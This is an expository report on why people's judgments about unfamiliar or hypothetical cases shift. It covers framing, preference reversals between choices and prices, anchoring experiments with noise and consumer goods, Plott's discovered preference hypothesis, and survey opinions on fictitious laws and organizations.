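# Instability of human judgments about unfamiliar and far-fetched cases

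## What it means for a judgment to be unstable

Psychologists, economists and philosophers often ask people about situations they have never encountered. The answers can change with the wording of the question, with the order of the questions, or from one day to the next. Researchers have studied these changes since the mid-twentieth century, at first with small gambles and later with surveys about public goods and with philosophical thought experiments.

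The philosopher Keith Lehrer published one such case in 1990. A man doesn't know that a small device in his head measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He never checks a thermometer, and he wonders only a little why he thinks about temperatures so often. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Does he know that it is 104 degrees?

Most people who read this will answer yes or no within seconds. Yet nobody has met such a man, and hardly anyone outside philosophy has wondered about him, so the answer was presumably not already in memory. A verdict on a described situation is called a case judgment, and several practices depend on such verdicts or on similar answers. Philosophers test theories of knowledge or blame against people's verdicts on imagined cases, including their own. Economists put a money value on goods that nobody trades, such as a wetland or cleaner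 air, by asking people what they would pay in a hypothetical market. Developers who want an AI system to learn human values can have it ask people about edge cases, which lie near the boundary of a rule or look unlike the examples from which the system learned the rule. All three groups treat the answer as a kind of measurement, but people may not have had a view to measure until they were asked.

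### Three pictures of preference

In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler approached that question through an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". On the first view, a preference is like a body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone takes it, and people report it as best they can, perhaps with some bias. On the second, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people form the preference during elicitation, which includes the question, its wording, the response format and the setting.

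Tversky and Thaler thought the third picture best fitted the experiments on choice. The psychologist Paul Slovic agrees in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, surgical treatments and the state of the environment. People facing these decisions have no "master list" to read an answer from.

The meaning of a changed answer depends on whether people already have a preference when they are asked or form one while answering. If the preference already exists, as a temperature does before anyone measures it, conflicting answers point to measurement error, and a better method or an average of many answers will come nearer the truth. But if people form the preference while answering, neither of two conflicting answers misreports anything, and asking a third time will not settle which was the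 real one.

The third picture is easy to overstate, because a new preference may be constructed from old and firm values. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) say that people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values because they cannot know what they want in every possible situation. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but has a disposition toward sweet foods, and who prefers chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. They concede that researchers can hardly test whether such a disposition or the immediate surroundings produced any particular choice.

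The word "constructed" is also ambiguous. According to Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, in *Values and preferences* (2011), it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it at the time of choice. An answer calculated on the spot can still be stable, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 on paper and gets 408 every time. Here, a constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering instead of retrieving it from memory. Whether it is also unstable is an empirical question.

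### The invariance requirements

Experimenters look for construction by testing invariance, which theories of rational choice usually take for granted. Description invariance means that a person's preference between options does not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance that it does not depend on the method of asking. Slovic points out that if either fails, the person cannot be represented as maximizing utility, that is, as always picking the option highest on a single scale of value.

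Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), state the first requirement as follows: if a person would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, both should lead to the same choice even when the person has not reflected. They illustrate its failure with a study of treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 people having surgery live through the post-operative period, while others read that 10 die. For radiation therapy, the first group read that all live through the treatment, and the second that none die during it. Both groups also received the figures for one year and five years, again as survivors or as deaths. Of those who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation therapy, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by describing the same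 facts in different words.

For procedure invariance Slovic offers an analogy with weighing. A shopkeeper can find the heavier of two objects by setting them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and the order comes out the same. With preferences, the counterpart of the pan balance is a direct choice between two options, and the counterpart of the sliding scale is a rating or a price for each. Suppose that *B* is a bet, that *C* is the sum of money a person names as worth exactly as much as the bet, and that *X* is any sum at all. Procedure invariance then requires two things:

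- the person prefers *B* to *X* if and only if *C* is greater than *X*;
- the person is indifferent between *B* and *X* if and only if *C* equals *X*.

People who choose one bet and yet put the higher price on the other, a pattern called preference reversal, seem to violate this outright.

Such a violation can be used to argue for construction. If the person had already held a ranking and each procedure had only revealed it, both procedures would have produced the same ranking. They did not, so at least one procedure affected the ranking it produced. However, this does not show that the person held no ranking beforehand.

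Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe two other ways the pattern could arise. A person might have circular preferences, preferring the long-shot bet to some sum of money, that sum to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. She will then price the long shot above the sum and the safer bet below it, but still choose the safer bet, reporting her preferences accurately at every step. Her preferences might also be imprecise, so that over 100 independent choices between a bet and a given sum, she would take the bet about 77 times and the money the rest. Under some conditions, this random variation can combine with the layout of the task to produce a pattern that looks systematic.

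On a third reading, anomalies are errors people make in stating preferences they do have. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) examines this proposal. The hypothesis in its title comes from the economist Charles Plott. Kahneman rejected it, although, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, he and Tversky had argued in their early work that people would normally correct their departures from the standard theory when they could. The two sides should expect different effects from practice. If people have an underlying ranking, experience and feedback should uncover it, and choices and prices should converge. But convergence would not show that the ranking existed beforehand, since practice might have created it.

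An apparent violation of description invariance raises a separate doubt about whether the two descriptions were equivalent for the reader. Sarah Fisher, a researcher at University College London, argues that many apparent framing effects may not violate the principle at all, because people do not always recognize that two descriptions pick out the same thing. A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. A host who calls a glass half empty, for example, may be hinting that it used to be full. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently under different frames, and that arguments for and against description invariance do little to change their views. This is a difficulty for Tversky and Kahneman's formulation, which rests on what people would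 accept on reflection. Framing effects still occur, but a researcher has to show that the wordings were equivalent before calling the answers unstable.

### Instability, disagreement, inconsistency and error

Instability is a change in a person's or group's answers when nothing relevant to the right answer has changed. A juror's judgment is probably unstable if she changes her verdict because the lawyers spoke in a different order, but changing it because of new evidence is not instability.

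People can disagree even when each person's judgment is stable. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalyzed a large cross-cultural study in which participants read about a deterministic universe and said whether an agent there could have free will. About 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant differences between regions of the world. Roughly half of these people must be wrong, whichever answer is right, but each of them might give the same answer tomorrow. Knobe also calls large differences between demographic groups "unstable", but here those count as disagreements.

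Judgments are inconsistent when they do not fit together. In an experiment by Knobe and Shaun Nichols, all participants read about a deterministic "Universe A". Some were then asked whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and most said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and children, and most of them held him fully responsible. These answers are inconsistent, but people might keep giving both, year after year and in any mood. They also need not feel torn about either answer, which is why Knobe treats conflict, where two psychological processes pull a person in opposite directions, as a separate phenomenon.

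Error is different from all of these, because a stable judgment can still be wrong. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is stable but inaccurate. It is safer to infer error from instability. If a question has one right answer, and a person says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, one of those answers was wrong. If the question asks only what the person prefers, even this inference is doubtful, because on the third of Tversky and Thaler's pictures there is no prior fact for either answer to get wrong.

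Knobe's definition of instability is unusual because it excludes framing effects. In a test of instability, as he understands it, every participant gets the same question word for word, and the experimenter varies something else, for instance by making some participants feel disgusted and others calm. Framing effects involve different wordings, so he counts them as inconsistencies. This distinction makes some sense, since a person may steadily prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other. From here on, however, this report uses "instability" in a wider sense that includes framing effects, because with either kind of effect the answer depends on something that should not matter, which creates much the same difficulty for anyone who has to rely on it. When Knobe concludes that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable, he is using his narrower sense, and he does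 not deny that rewording a case can change the verdict.

### Two study designs

Researchers can detect instability with a between-subjects design, which compares different people under different conditions, or a within-subjects design, which compares one person's answers across conditions. The lung cancer study was between-subjects, since separate groups read the two versions. The two designs can give very different impressions of the same population.

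Imagine that 100 people judge the case of the man with the device in his head, once in a quiet room and once in a noisy one, and that their answers to "Does he know?" fall out like this:

| Quiet room | Noisy room | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| No | No | 20 |

In each room, 60 of the 100 people say yes. A between-subjects study that drew separate groups from this population would find that about 60% say yes in each room and might well report that noise has no effect, even though 40 of the 100 people give different answers in the two rooms.

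Now suppose that only 45 people say yes in the noisy room. At least 15 people must have switched, and exactly 15 did if every switch was from yes to no. But the totals would be the same if 55 people moved from yes to no and 40 moved the other way, for 95 switchers. In general, if *a* people go from yes to no and *b* go from no to yes, the total changes by the difference between *a* and *b*, while the number of switchers is their sum, which is never smaller than the difference. A shift in an average therefore gives only a lower limit on how many people would switch. In the lung cancer study, the gap was 26 percentage points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and ignoring sampling error, at least 26% of such people would choose differently under the other description, and the share could be as high as 62%.

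A within-subjects study counts the switchers directly, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which hides instability. The first question may also affect the second answer. Loomes and Pogrebna note that people who face exactly the same task twice within a short time often answer somewhat differently, so the noise may not have caused all 40 people in the table to switch. To find out how many switched because of it, an experimenter has to repeat each version of the question.

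In *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, Li and Loomes (2022) asked respondents to choose between a later payment, such as £2,500 in five years, and each of eleven sums available today, from £400 to £1,400. Each choice came up four times, with unrelated tasks in between. To explain their scoring, Li and Loomes describe two hypothetical respondents. One always takes the money today if the sum is £1,200 or more, and never if it is less. The other takes £1,400 all four times, £1,300 three times, £1,200 and £1,100 twice each, £1,000 once, and nothing lower. Both take the immediate money in 12 of 44 choices, and the method values the later payment at £1,150 for both, although only the second gave conflicting answers, at four of the eleven sums.

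## Laboratory experiments on choices and prices

People choosing between gambles attend mostly to the odds, while people putting a price on a gamble attend mostly to the money. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern in 1968 and drew a prediction from it: with the right pair of bets, the same person should choose one and put the higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the prediction with pairs such as this:

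- the safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is the average amount it would pay over many plays. For the safer bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. These values differ by only a cent, so a person could sensibly prefer either bet. But if procedure invariance holds, someone who prefers the safer bet will not ask more money for the long shot.

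In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in twelve such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the results for six pairs that had no bet in common, and say that the results for the other six were virtually the same. In the six reported pairs, the students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot, and 127 of the students did so every time they had chosen the safer bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, so they were not indifferent between the bets. The ratings were just as high for choices they later contradicted.

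Perhaps they were merely careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with a small model. Suppose that the safer bet is truly preferred with probability *p*, whichever way one asks, and that people slip with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. The observed shares of answers were these:

| | Safer bet priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | *a* = 0.085 | *b* = 0.425 |
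| Chose the long shot | *c* = 0.031 | *d* = 0.459 |

A person can land in cell *b* by preferring the safer bet and slipping on the price, or by preferring the long shot and slipping on the choice, so *b* = *p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*). The other cells work the same way, and solving for *p* gives

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)) ≈ 0.29.

No probability satisfies this, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The model comes closest at *p* = 0.5, but then *b* and *c* should be equal, and *b* was about fourteen times *c*. These results rule out simple slips that occur at one fixed rate in each task, but not imprecise preferences, where the amount of random variation can depend on the bet.

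The size of the effect depends on what kind of price people give. When 66 other students named the most they would pay for each bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, their prices for the long shots averaged 4 cents below expected value, compared with $3.56 above it for selling prices. These students made the predicted reversal, pricing the long shot higher, after about half of their choices of the safer bet. They made the opposite reversal after about a quarter of their choices of the long shot.

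The third experiment used real money and only 14 students, each of whom gave every answer three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. A roulette wheel generated offers for the bets. If an offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise he played the bet. Under this rule, which economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, students gained nothing by exaggerating their prices, because a student's price determined only whether he sold the bet, not how much he received for it. Six of the 14 students still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes.

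Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with one student. Three times he had chosen a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. Yet he priced the likely win at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could in principle sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the likely win, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Of eleven students who heard that their answers were inconsistent, six changed something after a little persuasion, three only after the experimenter explained this "money pump", and two refused to change anything. Their refusal is not absurd, because the pump works only on someone who will buy at his own selling price, and the students who named buying prices offered far less than the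 sellers asked.

### A casino, and a visit from the economists

Experiments on students playing for small sums are easy to criticize, so the same two psychologists repeated theirs on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports on 44 volunteers who played 53 complete games against a professional dealer. Seven of the players were dealers, and others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. They chose the safer of two favorable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal followed 10% of long-shot choices.

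The casino game also had unfavorable bets, which a player would pay to avoid. In each pair, one bet carried a small chance of a large loss and the other a larger chance of a small loss. Players chose the bet with the large loss 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they then priced it as the worse of the two. This rules out the explanation that reversals with favorable bets occur because people quote high prices out of bargaining habit or because they would rather play than sell. With unfavorable bets, that tendency would have worked against the reversal. The 76% is based on less data, though, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of responses, mostly because a player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

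They concluded that the bias comes from thinking rather than motivation, though the stakes were modest for such a conclusion. Players could set the value of a chip anywhere from 5 cents to $5, but nobody chose more than 25 cents, and in 32 of the 53 games a chip was worth 5 cents.

The finding was a bigger problem for economists, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen objections and possible artifacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott had economists run the sessions, paid for performance, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits. The reversals persisted. Others then raised the payoffs, laid the money out on a desk in front of the participant, or let participants trade bets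 with one another. The reversals still occurred, though at a somewhat lower rate when the money was on the desk.

Experimenters finally curbed preference reversal by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic credits Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether a few years later, with eradicating the effect this way, but Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced its incidence. Outside such markets, preference reversal has replicated about as well as any finding in the psychology of choice, and it occurs with consumer goods as well as gambles. In *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, O'Donnell (2019) found that people tended to offer more money for the useful item but to choose the enjoyable one.

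### How the form of the answer changes the weights

In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed a theory of contingent weighting, in which the weight a person gives to each feature of an option depends on the kind of answer required. This can produce a reversal between choices and prices. Suppose the safer bet scores 9 out of 10 for its odds and 3 for its prize, while the long shot scores 3 for its odds and 10 for its prize. If a person choosing between them gives the odds a weight of 0.6 and the prize 0.4, the safer bet scores higher, 6.6 to 5.8. If the same person, with the same knowledge of the same bets, gives the odds 0.4 and the prize 0.6 when pricing them, the long shot scores higher, 7.2 to 5.4.

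The weights could shift because prices and prizes are both sums of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic originally proposed that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downward for everything else, but not far enough. If she starts from $4, she hardly needs to adjust for a 1% risk. If she starts from the long shot's $16, she needs to adjust a lot and adjusts too little. The students' answers fit this account. In the experiment on buying prices, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize didn't affect their choices. The size of the possible losses strongly affected their choices but not their prices. When the experimenter pointed out to one student that he had ignored the odds in his price, he replied that choosing and bidding had given him "two different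 perspectives on the problem".

If reversals occur because prices and prizes are both in money, then prizes other than money should produce fewer of them. In a test Slovic describes, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local movie theaters. Reversals also occur when there is no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put the higher cash value on the later one.

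Choosing may also be biased toward whichever option is best on the most important feature, because picking that option is easier, and easier to defend afterwards, than working out how much of one thing is worth how much of another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. 67% chose the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same two programs with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers imply which program they would have chosen. For example, someone who says that the program that saved more lives would have to cost $30 million to be as good as the other, when it actually costs $55 million, evidently thinks $55 million is too much. By this measure, only 4% favored the program that saved more lives.

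Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman measured in 1990 how much each possible fault contributed to ordinary preference reversals. Their method brings in a sum of cash that lies between a person's two prices. The interviewed student, with prices of 400 and 550 points, might be offered 480. If he has chosen the safer bet over the long shot, his next two choices identify the fault:

| Long shot or cash? | Safer bet or cash? | Diagnosis |
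|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Circular preferences |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot priced too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both bets mispriced |

Circular preferences accounted for only 10% of the reversals. Nearly two-thirds came from people pricing the long shot higher than their choices implied, which suggests that the main cause was the prize's influence on the prices they set. The method can't establish that people's choices reflect their true preferences while their prices distort them, and contingent weighting gives no reason to think so.

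### Prices for an unpleasant noise

Bets involve arithmetic, which people may simply do badly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) wanted something that people could experience in full before pricing it, and that had no market price they could look up or remember. They chose a high-pitched scream played over headphones.

In the main experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard the noise for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would, hypothetically, listen again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, going through the three durations three times. A computer drew prices under a version of the roulette rule, so people did best by answering honestly. People who had first considered 50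 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and people who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more to hear longer noises. Overall, prices rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, and the ratios between durations were much the same whichever number people had started from. Ariely and colleagues use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for this combination, in which an irrelevant number sets the level of the prices but the prices still vary in an orderly way.

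Participants might have taken the 50 cents as a hint, for example about how harmful the noise was. So in the next experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their own social security number into dollars and cents, and considered whether they would listen again for that amount. The noises now lasted between 100 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it for $5.76. At the end, they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. These rankings had no detectable relation to the digits, which suggests that the number affected the price students asked for but not how unpleasant they found the noise.

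The first number people see seems to influence them most. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a different sum before pricing each. Half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same sums in reverse order. By the third noise both groups had seen all three sums, so if they had been treating them as information, their prices should have been about the same. Instead, those who started at 10 cents asked for 45, although they had just considered 90, while those who started at 90 asked for 63. The pattern does not depend on money. When students at Berkeley chose between drinking Gatorade mixed with vinegar and listening to the noise, they tolerated 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if an earlier question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three.

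The same method also worked on ordinary goods. Fifty-five business students considered buying wine, chocolates, a book and computer accessories, each at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, this maximum averaged $56 among students with numbers in the top fifth and $16 among those in the bottom fifth. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

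Ariely and colleagues suggest that people come to such questions with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether she would buy the average bottle for $25, she could answer either way. But once she says yes, she has committed herself to paying more than $25 for the rare bottle, and her later answers are consistent with that first one. An observer who saw only the later answers would think she had known from the start what each bottle was worth to her. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes do not even know whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

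### Later tests of anchoring on prices

Anchoring is the influence of a starting number on a later answer. In the classic tasks, people estimate facts. For example, they give higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a wheel of fortune stop at a high number. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, point out that the classic tasks have replicated well, but studies of what people like and would pay have given inconsistent results.

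The experiments by Ariely and colleagues probably overstate the effect of anchoring on prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. Chance may be part of the reason, since most of the original experiments had fewer than a hundred participants. The meta-analysis also found weaker anchoring with random numbers than with others, and weaker anchoring when people were selling than when they were buying. Some of the most striking results in *Coherent Arbitrariness* came from random digits and from people stating what they would accept, so those results should be the least likely to replicate at full size. At least one large experiment with a bottle of wine and a visibly random price found no anchoring.

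*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, covers anchoring of every kind. The overall effect remains large after a correction for publication bias, but it shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number. The meta-analysis also links monetary incentives to weaker anchoring, whereas Li and colleagues found no discernible difference. It is reasonable to keep the claim that a number people have just considered can shift the price they name, but to drop the claim that any arbitrary number will triple it.

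### Preferences that bend toward a decision

Making a decision can change the preferences that are supposed to guide it. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and waiting for job offers. The students rated how desirable they found various features of a job, such as a short commute or a medium-sized cubicle, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then received two offers, one with higher pay and longer vacations and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. Just after choosing, they rated the same features again.

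By then the students' ratings of the jobs' features had shifted toward the job they chose. A combined score of how far the ratings favored that job had risen from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later, after the students had read that both companies had moved out of state, the score was 0.10, not significantly different from the initial 0.41. A second experiment, with 82 students, used two pairs of jobs and a wait of only about 15 minutes. The shift had disappeared in three of the four groups of choosers. It persisted among those who had picked the better-paid job with the long commute, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

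These shifts strengthened preferences that people already had rather than reversing them. Most students chose the job that their first ratings had favored, but more confidently than those ratings warranted. Simon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the design. The questions at the moment of decision named the company, while the earlier and later ones did not, so a student may have rated the cubicle together with the salary that came with it. The job choice was also hypothetical.

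The shifts in the job study faded, whereas in the noise experiments the first number still had its effect after nine rounds of pricing. But those nine rounds took less than half an hour, and each asked for the same sort of price as the one before, so people could follow their own earlier prices. The students in the job study had earlier ratings too, but they had given the most recent ones while choosing between offers that no longer existed. Perhaps a constructed preference lasts as long as the person has some use for it. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when a decision recurs, or when its features are new to the person, as Hoeffler and Ariely had suggested in work on experience.

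### Plott's reply

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, came to see them as a stage that people pass through. He set out this view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel note that the hypothesis predicts stable preferences only after "sufficient" practice with an unfamiliar task, and they call the evidence mixed.

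Some of the evidence supports Plott's idea. Preference reversals became less common in some experimental markets, and *Preference Discovery*, which builds an economic model on the idea, lists other examples. The gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up often narrows with repeated choice. In experiments with induced values, where the experimenter sets an item's value by promising to buy it back at a fixed price, people's bids converge on that value.

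However, the experimenter assigns an induced value before anyone bids. People whose bids converge on it have learned how the auction works, but this isn't evidence that they arrive with a hidden value for a noise or a bottle of wine. Penalties for inconsistency have a similar drawback, because a person can stop her losses by settling on any consistent ranking, even one she has just made up.

A better test starts people from different arbitrary points and checks whether they end up in the same place. If practice uncovers a preference that was there all along, the starting point should stop mattering, but if practice merely settles a preference, people who start in different places should end in different places. Ariely and colleagues came close to this test with an auction. Groups of six to eight students first considered either 10 cents or a dollar as payment for hearing the noise, then bid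 over nine rounds for the chance to be paid to listen. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid, and the experimenter wrote every bid on a board for all to see. Bids converged within the groups but not between the two conditions. For a minute of noise, they averaged 67 cents in the groups that had started from 10 cents and $2.11 in those that had started from a dollar. Someone who watched only one group might well have concluded that the students were discovering a preference they already had.

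That is evidence against Plott's hypothesis, but it is not decisive. Nine rounds in 25 minutes is little practice, and the auction did not penalize inconsistency the way Cox and Grether's market did. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much practice is sufficient, so its defenders can attribute any failure to too little practice. To test it properly, an experimenter would have to train people for much longer, randomly assign them to different starting numbers and to training by choosing or by pricing, and then have them value new items a week later without penalties. Matching answers across all the groups would favor discovery, while answers that still depended on the training would favor construction.

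The two sides may also be right about different things. The students in *Coherent Arbitrariness* agreed that a keyboard was worth more than a trackball, and an arbitrary number did not change how they ranked the noise among other annoyances. They seem to have already had the preferences behind these comparisons but to have made up the dollar figures on the spot.

### From bets and noises to moral questions

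The anchoring results bear more on moral answers given as numbers, such as years in prison or sums in compensation, than on a verdict that an act is wrong, to which they do not transfer directly. Contingent weighting applies more widely because it requires only two conflicting considerations and two ways of answering, and both are common in moral questions. The highway problem, for example, set lives against money. Slovic also describes an experiment by Irwin and colleagues in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the air, for which there are nobler reasons, but to assign a higher cash value to the computer, which is the sort of thing that has a price. This reversal occurred in 41% of respondents.

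The laboratory evidence on far-fetched cases is less direct, because none of these experiments compared strange questions with familiar ones. They do show that judgments can be unstable even when the subject is familiar. Arbitrary digits changed the prices people put on wine and chocolate, and people who worked in casinos reversed their preferences over bets. But far-fetched cases give people less chance to learn from experience. The students could listen to the noise before they priced it, and participants in the harsher markets lost money when they contradicted themselves. Nobody can try living with a thermometer in their head, or lose money in a market by misjudging whether a man who has one knows the temperature. If preferences emerge through practice and feedback, as Plott held, judgments about such cases may be especially unstable, because people get the least of both there.

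## Surveys on matters the respondents have never considered

Someone who agrees with Plott can explain unstable answers about bets and noises by saying that people already had preferences and only needed more practice to discover them. Survey researchers can rule out this explanation by asking about something that does not exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that 33% of them took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who also published their results in 1980, asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% offered an opinion.

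Others have repeated the finding, though its size varies a lot. When Bishop and his colleagues asked about an invented "1995 Social Security Reform Act", 22–25% of respondents gave an opinion, according to *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, a Faunalytics article for animal advocates. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) lists results ranging from 10–15% in a British survey to about 70% in studies from 1951 and 2019.

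### Permission not to know

The share of people who give an opinion on an invented issue depends partly on how easily they can decline to answer. In an experiment that Bishop's group published in 1983, about 30% gave an opinion, but only 10% did when "don't know" was offered as an answer. Much the same happens with real subjects. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Only 4.7% said they didn't know when the question left that answer out, compared with 22.4% when the question included it. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, concluded that people give opinions on invented issues largely because the interview pressures them to answer.

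In August 2019, Andersen and colleagues surveyed 1,288 adults in Germany online, without an interviewer. They asked whether respondents had a mostly positive or mostly negative opinion of each of 14 organizations, six of which were made up. Half of the respondents saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip the question only by clicking "continue", and were not told that they could do so.

| Invented organization | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" button | Gave an opinion, with the button |
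|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 39% | 8% |

The button got rid of most opinions about the foundation, but nearly two-thirds of people still gave an opinion on the court. Such a button can also hide real opinions. Smith describes a 1956 election survey that let people answer either "no opinion" or "not sure, it depends". About a third of those who took neither side chose the second answer. If a survey offers only "don't know", researchers cannot distinguish these torn respondents from people who have never thought about the matter.

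### Clues in the name

Smith finds that people who judge an invented law are more likely to guess what it is about from its name than to confuse it with a real law, which seldom happens. Schuman and Presser asked about an obscure bill called the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many who backed it seem to have favored curbing inflation and inferred from the name that the act would do so. Schuman and Presser also found that about two-thirds of the people with an opinion on another bill, the Agricultural Trade Act, supported it, whereas people answering at random should have split evenly.

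Andersen and colleagues object that a lopsided result does not prove that people guessed at the meaning, since someone in a hurry may agree with everything. However, this is unlikely to fully explain their own figures. Without the button, 69% were positive about the Environmental Court and 17% negative, but the same people split evenly over the German Nuclear Forum, 33% to 33%. A general habit of approving would have favored both. The Herbert Schmaar Foundation, whose name gives no hint of what it does, drew the fewest opinions.

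Respondents gave three-quarters of their answers in less than 3.5 seconds, and they were slightly less likely to give an opinion when they took longer than their own average. Andersen and colleagues infer that people notice what a name suggests but answer with little effort. This timing evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because some respondents who had no button for declining may have been slow to decline only because they were looking for a way to do it.

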